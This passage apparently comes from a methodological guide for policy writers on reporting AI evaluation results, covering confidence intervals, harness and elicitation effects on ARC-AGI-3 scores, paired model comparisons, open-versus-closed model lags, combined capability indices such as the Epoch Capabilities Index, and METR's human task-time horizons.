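| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 |

The agent solved 44% of the tasks at least once, 13% every time, and about 27% in an average run. The first two figures cannot be calculated from the third. If every task had a 27% chance of success, the agent would solve 61% at least once and only 2% every time. The evaluator therefore has to count how many times the agent solved each task.

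An average score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 on a coding benchmark. The model's quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that tasks with a recorded pass tended to do worse when repeated, while tasks with a recorded failure tended to do better, and these changes cancelled out in the average. An author who plans to mention one striking success should therefore ask for that task to be run again, because a single recorded success is more likely than an average run to have been lucky.

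### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals account only for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts. Suppose that three of the 40 tasks in the example are broken and no model can solve them. The true success rate on the remaining 37 would be 54%, but the standard error would not reveal the problem. Grading errors distort some measures of reliability even more. The Princeton University researchers found that an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost all agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved.

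The elicitation gap can be about as large as the margin of error. AISI's improved cyber scaffold added nearly 10 percentage points, while the 95% interval in the example extends 11 points on either side of the score. Unlike chance error, which can raise or lower the score, weak elicitation nearly always lowers it. Extra attempts narrow the interval but do not correct this bias. With 100 attempts at each task, the interval for the 40 fixed tasks would shrink to about 49% to 51%, but the score could still be 10 points too low.

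The interval does not reflect poor validity either. If a model completed The Last Ones in 100 of 100 runs, the Wilson interval would be 96% to 100%, but the simulated network would still have no defenders. The author should state what the interval covers, then list the other problems separately and say which way they probably shift the result: "On tasks like these 40, the model succeeded about half the time (95% interval 39% to 61%, chance error only). Three tasks may be faulty and the evaluator tried only one scaffold, so the true figure is probably higher."

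## Comparing models tested under different conditions

A gap between two models' scores shows a difference in ability only if the evaluator tested both models fairly. Evaluators can do this in two ways. A *matched comparison* gives every model the same tasks, scaffold, budget and number of attempts, though this can favour a model that happens to suit the shared setup. A *best-effort comparison* gives each model the best setup anyone has found for it, which can favour a model whose testers worked harder to find a good one.

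UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a 2026 summary of talks among government evaluators, accepts both best-case testing and testing under expected use, depending on the objective. But it is important not to compare one model's best-case score with another model's score under expected use.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that an agent has to learn without instructions. Its scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

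The lower score comes from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

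| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, because each is the best result in its column. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

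A report can use the 62.7% result to compare Astra with other models on the same interface. It can use the 99.9% result to describe what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. It can't use the 99.9% result to show that Astra is ahead of another company's model until that model has run with its own provider's features.

OpenAI had argued for such settings two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained its reasoning and compacted its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on evaluations with its settings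 because they match real use of its products. That is a good reason to use them for assessing OpenAI's products, but a comparison between companies needs equivalent settings for the other companies' models.

A widely repeated comparison gave Astra 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, not thirteen. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings instead would still not give a matched comparison, because that score comes from the public games and Astra's comes from a semi-private set. Without those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the choice of games affects the result.

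Comparisons with people need the same care. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. The human testers had no code interpreter, and ARC Prize warns that the results from this harness reflect the model and its tools together.

### Matching tasks, budgets and versions of the test

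For a matched comparison, the author should first keep only the tasks that every model attempted. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) used 70 of the institute's 96 narrow cyber tasks to compare new models with old ones. Dropping tasks can hide a difference between models if the dropped tasks are the hardest. The institute therefore repeated the analysis with all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, and each open model still had the same closest match among the closed models.

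Budgets should match too, because newer models often gain more from extra tokens. But the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. In the same study, a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek. A report on what criminals can afford should match spending, while a report on which model is more capable can match tokens.

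The number of attempts matters most when a task counts as solved after a single success, because a model given more attempts has more chances to succeed. An average success rate does not have this bias, but it is less precise with fewer attempts.

When the test suite changes, the evaluator should rerun an older model on the new version. Suppose an old model scored 40% on the original suite, and a new one scores 55% after the evaluator has repaired some faulty tasks. If the old model scores 50% on the repaired suite, only 5 of the 15 points come from the new model being better. Rerunning two or three models of different ability is safer, because repairs to very hard tasks will help only the strongest. At least one should be an open-weight model, because its developer can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. When many models have been tested on partly overlapping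 sets of benchmarks, statistical linking can also make their scores comparable.

### Comparing task by task

Once two models have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each task before averaging. This is a *paired comparison*. In the following invented example, an old and a new model each make ten attempts at ten tasks, and the table shows the number of successes:

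| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4.7 |
| New model | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Difference | +1 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1.2 |

The old model scores 47% and the new one 59%. Calculated separately, their standard errors are about 12 points each, so error bars like those in the Trends Report would run from 35% to 59% and from 47% to 71%, overlapping widely. Combining the two gives a standard error of 17 points for the difference (√(12.4² + 11.6²)), which is more than the 12-point difference.

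The paired calculation uses the bottom row of the table:

standard error of the difference = standard deviation of the task differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

The differences have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the standard error is 13 ÷ √10, or about 4 points. With only ten tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 3 to 21 points. The new model is probably better on tasks like these, but its advantage could be small.

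Both calculations use the same 200 attempts. Most of the uncertainty in each model's score comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks. Both models were tested on the same mix, so that part cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. With a separate set of tasks for each model, the evaluator would need about 170 tasks per model to reach the same precision. Pairing would not improve precision if how hard a task was for one model were unrelated to how hard it was for the other.

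A paired comparison requires task-level results, and many published sources give only averages. An author with only averages can still use the combined standard error, but will often miss differences like the one in the example.

### Dating a model and its checkpoints

A trend compares models across time, so a wrong date can distort it as much as a wrong score. In the AI Security Institute's Trends Report, some early scores come from checkpoints newer than the plotted release date. Suppose a model scored 20% at release, a later checkpoint of it scored 30%, and a new model released a year after the first scored 60%. If the chart plotted the checkpoint's score at the first model's release date, it would show a rise of 30 points, although the released models had improved by 40.

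However, later checkpoints are not always better. Epoch AI's May 2026 table of Capabilities Index scores lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.0 and the June version at 121.8. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the decline may not be real, but an author can't assume that using a later checkpoint always makes progress look slower.

The same table gives two dates for each model. For o3, the publication date is 20 December 2024 and the version's release date is 16 April 2025. This four-month gap is as long as some estimates of the whole lag between open and closed models. The report's author should plot every score at the release date of the checkpoint that produced it.

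### The lag between open and closed models

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can use the capability without the developer's safeguards. The lag therefore indicates roughly how long defenders have to prepare. The Trends Report calculates it by counting the months until an open model matches or beats a leading closed model's score. The lag was 4 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and at most 8 months on METR's tasks.

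The AI Security Institute suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Developers trailing the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, like those in the Artificial Analysis index, or open models may struggle more with long agentic tasks. The institute's July 2026 study gives some support to the second explanation. The institute judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only to Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2.

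| Yardstick for GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Release of closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI's cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

These three lags describe one open model, so the differences must come from how each lag was measured. UK AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because UK AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the necessary cyber skills.

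The institute's headline lag of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, lags. V4-Pro trailed by 5 months on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out 7 months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

The measured lag also depends on the direction of the calculation. The Trends Report measures forward from a closed model to the first open model that matches it, while the July study measures back from an open model. In the May 2026 table from Epoch AI, the open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model in the table with at least that score is Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the backward lag is 5 months. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and the first open model in the table to match it is also Kimi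 K2.6, so the forward lag is about eight and a half months. Both calculations are correct. Forward lags tend to be longer because they include the wait for an open model to reach the closed model's score, whereas the closed model identified by measuring back is usually ahead of the open one.

A forward calculation also depends on tiny differences in score. Another open model, GLM-5.1, had missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points two weeks earlier, on an index whose uncertainty ranges are about ten points wide. A closed model that no open model has matched yet has no completed lag, and leaving such models out makes the average lag too short because the longest lags haven't ended yet.

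Epoch AI itself estimates an average lag of 4 months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was 3 months, or about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are only 2.7 points apart in the May table, so the scale or the scores evidently changed between editions. The 7 and 8 points are therefore not comparable, and the two estimates are poor evidence that the lag grew. The lag on a single skill can also differ from the overall lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

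The July study provides better evidence of a trend because UK AISI compares the result with its own earlier measurements, which put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing might not continue; UK AISI says the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The lag could also be shorter for a determined attacker than for UK AISI, because it did little to improve the open models' performance and did not run them through their developers' own services.

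For a minister, comparing a model with others released on known dates is clearer than giving the gap in months. For example, a report could say: "On the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the best open-weight model it had tested by July 2026 performed about as well as leading closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026."

### When several institutes run the same tests

Government institutes have held joint testing exercises to find out how far their methods agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a larger one on agents later in 2025. After the second exercise, the network reported that experts in the languages tested had found errors in the automated results.

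*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on agents, which had nine participants and two strands. In the cyber strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7, then changed one setting at a time. They ran the prompt tests at a temperature of 1.0, so they compared those results with a separate baseline at the same temperature.

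Most of the changes had little effect. Removing one tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F. However, other settings already limited the randomness of Model F's output and not Model E's, so the two models were not under the same conditions even at the same temperature. Running both at a temperature of 1.0 would have looked like a matched comparison but put Model E at a disadvantage.

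UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the full report, reports that Model F got worse. The full report's charts and statistical analysis both indicate that it was Model E, so the labels were probably swapped in the summary. An author who relied on the summary would have warned readers about the wrong model.

These findings seem to conflict with a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The cyber strand is weak evidence against that lesson, because it covered only two models and a few variations, and both models did so badly on Cybench that a harmful change could hardly lower their scores. Single runs would have been unreliable on Intercode. Model F passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so on 39.

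The other strand tested in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Singapore ran the main tests, and each institute then judged the results in one to three languages. The human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a transcript showed harm. Some forced every result into pass or fail, while others more readily marked it "not applicable". They also disagreed about the tasks themselves, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

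Model A behaved safely on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. Different institutes judged different languages, so the spread may partly reflect differences in the annotators' strictness rather than in the model's safety. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English judgments, which reduces this problem for English. A better design would have every institute judge the same sample of English transcripts, so that analysts could estimate each institute's leniency and adjust for it. Translation also introduced errors when a name changed in a task but not in the tool that the agent had to use.

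The two language models used as judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of results on average, so they could not replace a common human standard. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

The network's 2026 statement draws on some of this experience to set out eight points of agreement. These include a stated objective for every evaluation, methods that others can repeat, checks such as transcript analysis, and a separate description of each evaluation and its elicitation. Members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, whether every evaluation needs a model of how harm would occur, or what to prioritise when money is short. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do it. ARC Prize publishes both harness results with labels, which is one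 workable approach for a benchmark.

The network also left open how much evaluators should share. Withholding dangerous tasks protects the public, but without task-level results outsiders can't make paired comparisons. Institutes could exchange those results privately and publish only the differences. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members met again in Seoul to continue the work, and links to the network's best-practice guide.

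## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Even a fair comparison between two models usually covers only one benchmark, but a minister who asks whether AI systems are improving overall needs evidence from many. Evaluators often combine that evidence into an *index*, a single number for each model calculated from its scores on different benchmarks. Which model ranks first can depend on how the index is calculated.

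### What goes wrong with an average

The simplest index is the average score. In this invented example, A is the oldest model and C the newest:

| Model | Old test | Middle test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 60% | Not tested | 77% |
| B | 98% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 74% | 13% | 59% |

Model A ranks first, although Model B beat it on both of the tests A took. A leads only because it did not take the hard test. If A had scored 2% on that test, its average would have been 52% and it would have ranked last.

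B would then lead C by one point, entirely because of the old test. All three models score close to the maximum on that test, where the remaining errors may come from faulty questions or badly formatted answers, so the gap between 98% and 90% is weak evidence of a difference in ability. Without the old test, C would lead B by 43.5% to 41%. The ranking has gone from A, B, C to C, B, A without any change in the models.

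An index that used only the two tests every model took would rank the models B, C, A, but it would leave out the hard test, where they have the most room to improve. Weights can help when they reflect how the system will be used. A department that expects to use a system for drafting four times as often as for coding can reasonably give the drafting score four times the weight of the coding score. There is no obvious set of weights for a claim about AI in general, and weighting can't fill in a missing score.

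### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with missing scores by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They treat a model's score as a function of its ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is nearly flat far above or below that point, so a saturated test hardly affects the comparison between two strong models.

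A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as a model's index value increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

The method adapts *item response theory* (IRT), which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Standard IRT uses answers to individual questions, while the ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, because many sources publish nothing more detailed.

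Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of these benchmarks itself, takes the scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

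Epoch AI adjusts the scores before using them:

- It rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero. With four options, 70% becomes 60%.
- It rescales tests with known faults so that the best achievable score is 100%. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had errors in 43% of its problems, so 40% becomes about 70%. This overstates a model's ability if it earned some of its points on faulty problems.
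- It takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, which favours models tested at more settings.

### Linking an old test to a new one by hand

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
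| C | Not tested | 73% |

With a slope of 1, the log-odds of a score equal ability minus difficulty. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Set the old test's difficulty at 0. A scored 50%, so its ability is also 0.
2. B's 88% on the old test has log-odds of about 2, so B's ability is 2.
3. B's 27% on the new test has log-odds of about −1, so the new test's difficulty is 3.
4. C's 73% on the new test has log-odds of about 1, so C's ability is 4.

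A and C have no test in common, but B's results put them four units apart. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the new test and 98% for C on the old one.

These estimates all depend on B. If a better scaffold raised B's score on the new test to 35%, the new test would look easier and C's estimated ability would fall to 3.6, even though nobody had retested C. The real index has many linking models, which makes it less sensitive to any one of them. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value may still shift when other results come in.

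The example has an exact solution because it has four scores and four unknowns. With real data, no set of values matches every score, so software searches for the values that come closest overall. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian calculation that also estimates how noisy each benchmark's scores are, so noisier benchmarks have less influence.

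### The scale and its uncertainty

The equation uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged. Multiplying them all by five and dividing the slopes by five would also leave the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit.

Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, an old test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, they put the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort at 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for the two models. The gain is only ten points after nearly two and a half years of progress, on a test that is close to saturation.

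The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C in the example were these two anchors, each unit would equal 5 points, B would score 140, and the new test's difficulty would be 145. A score of 140 means only that a model is about halfway between the two anchors.

Epoch AI gives a 90% credible interval for each model. In its data from around September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0) and o1 scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). These intervals don't overlap, so o1 is very probably more capable by this measure. The anchors have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition, and every interval describes a model's position relative to them.

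The difficulty of a new benchmark is harder to estimate. If every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard test and an extremely hard one look nearly the same. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

### Messier: the same idea with individual tasks

Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, built a scale from results on individual tasks. Their collection holds 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks with 11,891 tasks. They used the *Rasch model*, the simplest form of IRT:

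probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The equation is the ECI's curve with every slope set to 1. A model whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1 succeeds 73% of the time. If every model attempted every task equally often, the Rasch ranking would be the same as the ranking by average score. The two rankings differ only when models have attempted different tasks, as they nearly always have in a collection like this.

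Many models in the collection have results with several scaffolds, so for each model and benchmark, Krsteski and colleagues kept the scaffold with the highest success rate. The result is a best-effort comparison, which favours models that more people have tried to improve. SWE-bench Verified has results from 192 combinations of model and scaffold, while six other benchmarks, which the researchers ran themselves, have results from only five models, all in one scaffold.

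The researchers then compared their ranking of 74 models with the ECI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics.

These correlations are high, but in a list of 74 models, a rank correlation of 0.84 still corresponds to a typical difference of about 12 places. A high correlation is also easier to reach when a list mixes old, weak models with new, strong ones, since almost any test would separate the two groups. A minister is more likely to ask about the order of the top five, which the overall correlation hardly measures. Krsteski and colleagues warn against treating the estimates for sparsely tested models as a global ranking.

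### Why agreement does not show that an index measures risk

Two scales that agree are probably measuring something stable, but their agreement doesn't establish what that is. Messier and the ECI share several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, so they would agree to some extent even if those benchmarks mainly measured skill at taking benchmarks.

Neither scale includes any data on harm. Risk also depends on a model's safeguards, who can obtain it and what else an attacker would need. Two models with the same index value pose different risks if one refuses to help with dangerous biology and anyone can download and modify the other. To show that an index tracks a risk, researchers would have to compare it with evidence closer to harm, such as the results of uplift studies.

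### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues use a single number because it is simple and predicts scores fairly well, though they acknowledge that it cannot fully describe what a model can do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse.

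Agent benchmarks fit a single ranking less well. When Krsteski and colleagues divided their agent benchmarks into five groups, the strongest common pattern explained 55% of the variation between models, but across individual benchmarks it explained only 25% to 33.5%. Those figures are probably too low, because the researchers filled gaps in the data with averages, which weakens real correlations. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that all these tests measure one ability.

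Adding dimensions makes the results less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the ECI with four kinds of ability and adds groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which shifted the projected dates for AI overtaking the top human groups by a few months to years.

### Who chooses the weights

The ECI gives an ability more weight when many benchmarks test it and many models have scores on those benchmarks. Nobody sets these weights directly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark implies an ability of 2 and its score on a legal benchmark implies an ability of 1. If the two benchmarks have equal weight, the combined estimate is 1.5. Splitting the coding benchmark in two raises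 the estimate to about 1.67, even though the model's answers are the same.

The September 2026 list includes FrontierMath as two sets of tiers, and ARC-AGI and OSWorld in two versions each. The two parts of each benchmark differ in difficulty, so they are not duplicates, but a model that is unusually good at ARC-AGI's puzzles may still benefit twice.

Using task-level data solves the splitting problem, because regrouping the tasks doesn't change the data. But benchmarks with more tasks then count for more. In Messier, the tests of whether an agent picks the right software function contain 2,151 tasks, while RE-Bench, a test of AI research, contains five. Repeated attempts at the same task also count separately.

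More importantly for policy, the ECI tends to reduce the influence of a benchmark whose scores don't move with the rest, because its calculation gives that benchmark a shallow slope or treats it as noisy. This is sensible for a measure of general ability, but it means that a model that suddenly improved at one dangerous skill would barely move the index.

### Selective reporting and changes of version

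Companies choose which scores to publish, which could inflate the index. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's average rate. Random groupings of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The result is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the test could detect only a large effect, and it can't detect a company that hides one bad score.

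Epoch AI limits the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether a model scores well or badly. Nearly all the benchmarks that rely on developers' reports are old ones such as MMLU, so the remaining bias probably affects older models most.

Honest scores from different sources can also differ, as with the two MMLU results that Batzner and colleagues describe. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. After the correction for guessing, these become 53% and 40%. If the model's only score came from a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, this difference would change its index by about 2.6 points.

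The index also changes over time. It combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 by September. The discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the upper anchor as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, whereas the current documentation names only GPT-5 and uses the best score across effort levels. A report's author should take every value from one edition of the index, state its date and save the table. The evidence record should also note that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and that two of the paper's five authors work there. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

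### Stating a theory of capability

Averages and item response scales can disagree because they define capability differently. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators should state and justify their definition, which it calls a theory of capability. Averaging treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory assumes that the chance of answering a question correctly depends on a hidden ability and the question's difficulty. *Cognitive diagnostic models* assume separate skills, such as addition and subtraction, and require the evaluator to specify which skills each question needs. They also allow for an AI model making a mistake despite having the skills, or guessing correctly without them.

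Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven open models on eight tasks. Averaging and IRT mostly gave the same ranking. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and received a lower ability estimate on one of them, because that task had easier questions. The skill-based results depended on which skills the researchers included. When they added "world knowledge" and reanalyzed the same answers, estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, because some wrong answers could now count as missing knowledge instead.

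One proposal is a short form in which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusion would still hold under another theory. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the first entry might read, "A higher value means a higher expected score on benchmarks like these."

One objection is that engineers need quick, standard numbers and can tolerate some ambiguity about what they measure. Another is that a score is useful if it predicts real outcomes, whatever ability it reflects. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but reply that unstated assumptions mislead people who reuse a score for a different purpose, as policy reports routinely do. The objection about prediction would be stronger if anyone had shown that a general index predicts the harms ministers ask about.

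### One index or a profile

A general index is most useful for following progress over several years. Epoch AI notes that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but an index can extend the trend by linking old tests to new ones. The trend also depends fairly little on which tests are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the estimated rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases.

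A *profile* reports each domain separately and can reveal weaknesses that an index hides. Krsteski and colleagues averaged the best available result on every task within each group of benchmarks. The resulting frontier scores were 97% for choosing software functions, 80% for programming and 57% for office and professional work. The best agent could differ from task to task, so perhaps no single agent reached these scores.

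Profiles also depend on scoring rules. One legal benchmark grades each task with 23 to 194 checks. Agents passed every check in 0.17% of attempts but passed 29% of the checks on average. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agents got almost nothing right.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from a broader fit and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in one domain. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall record suggests. But the method scales all the domains to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these values can't show that mathematics is improving faster than programming. That comparison requires scores on a fixed set of tasks in each domain.

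The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cyber version. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a value on the cyber index but not on the general one, so a report that relied on the general index would leave that model out.

| Policy question | Evidence to use |
|---|---|
| Are leading AI systems improving overall? | The general index, with all values from one edition |
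| How far does one group of models trail another? | The general index with its intervals, checked against tests in the domain of interest |
| Which kinds of work can AI systems do best? | A profile of scores, with the scoring rule for each test |
| Could this model help someone attack a network? | Cyber tests, red-teaming and uplift studies |
| Should a department buy this system? | Tests on the department's own tasks |
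| Which new models should an institute examine first? | The general index and domain scores together |

The general index is better suited to prompting further tests than to serving as a legal threshold, such as one requiring extra safeguards for every model above 155. A new edition of the index could move a model across the threshold even if the model hadn't changed. A specialised system with a dangerous skill could also stay below it, so a low value should never exempt a model from further tests.

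## Expressing capability as human task time

A minister can use an index value of 155 to see that one model is ahead of another, but not to see what either can do. Many reports therefore compare models with people, saying for example that a model matches an expert, handles apprentice-level work, or finishes jobs that take a skilled person an hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this *capability anchoring* because it ties an abstract ability to a scale that readers already understand.

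### Experts, experience and time

An expert baseline compares people and models on the same test. AISI's biology experts scored 38%, so readers can easily see when a model overtakes them. After that, the baseline is less useful, because few readers know what scoring 60% higher than people with PhDs would mean in a laboratory.

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by how much experience a person would need. Officials who hire security staff can picture what an apprentice-level task involves, but the label's reliability depends on the evidence that apprentices can do the tasks and less experienced people can't. With only four levels, a model can also improve a lot without reaching the next one.

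A time horizon puts every task on one scale, from seconds to days, so a trend line can continue after models overtake experts. Its weakness is that a short task can still be hard. An expert might need ten minutes for something an apprentice couldn't finish in a month. METR times skilled people, so it would count this as a ten-minute task. A report about AI help for novices should therefore give the experience level of the people timed as well as the time.

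### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method, as described by METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and by Nguyen and Fithian, has six steps:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that are self-contained and that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR typically gets about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took 1 hour and 4 hours, the result is 2 hours (√(1 × 4)).
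3. METR chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens.
4. Software fits a curve to the results: ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the model's overall level, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles.
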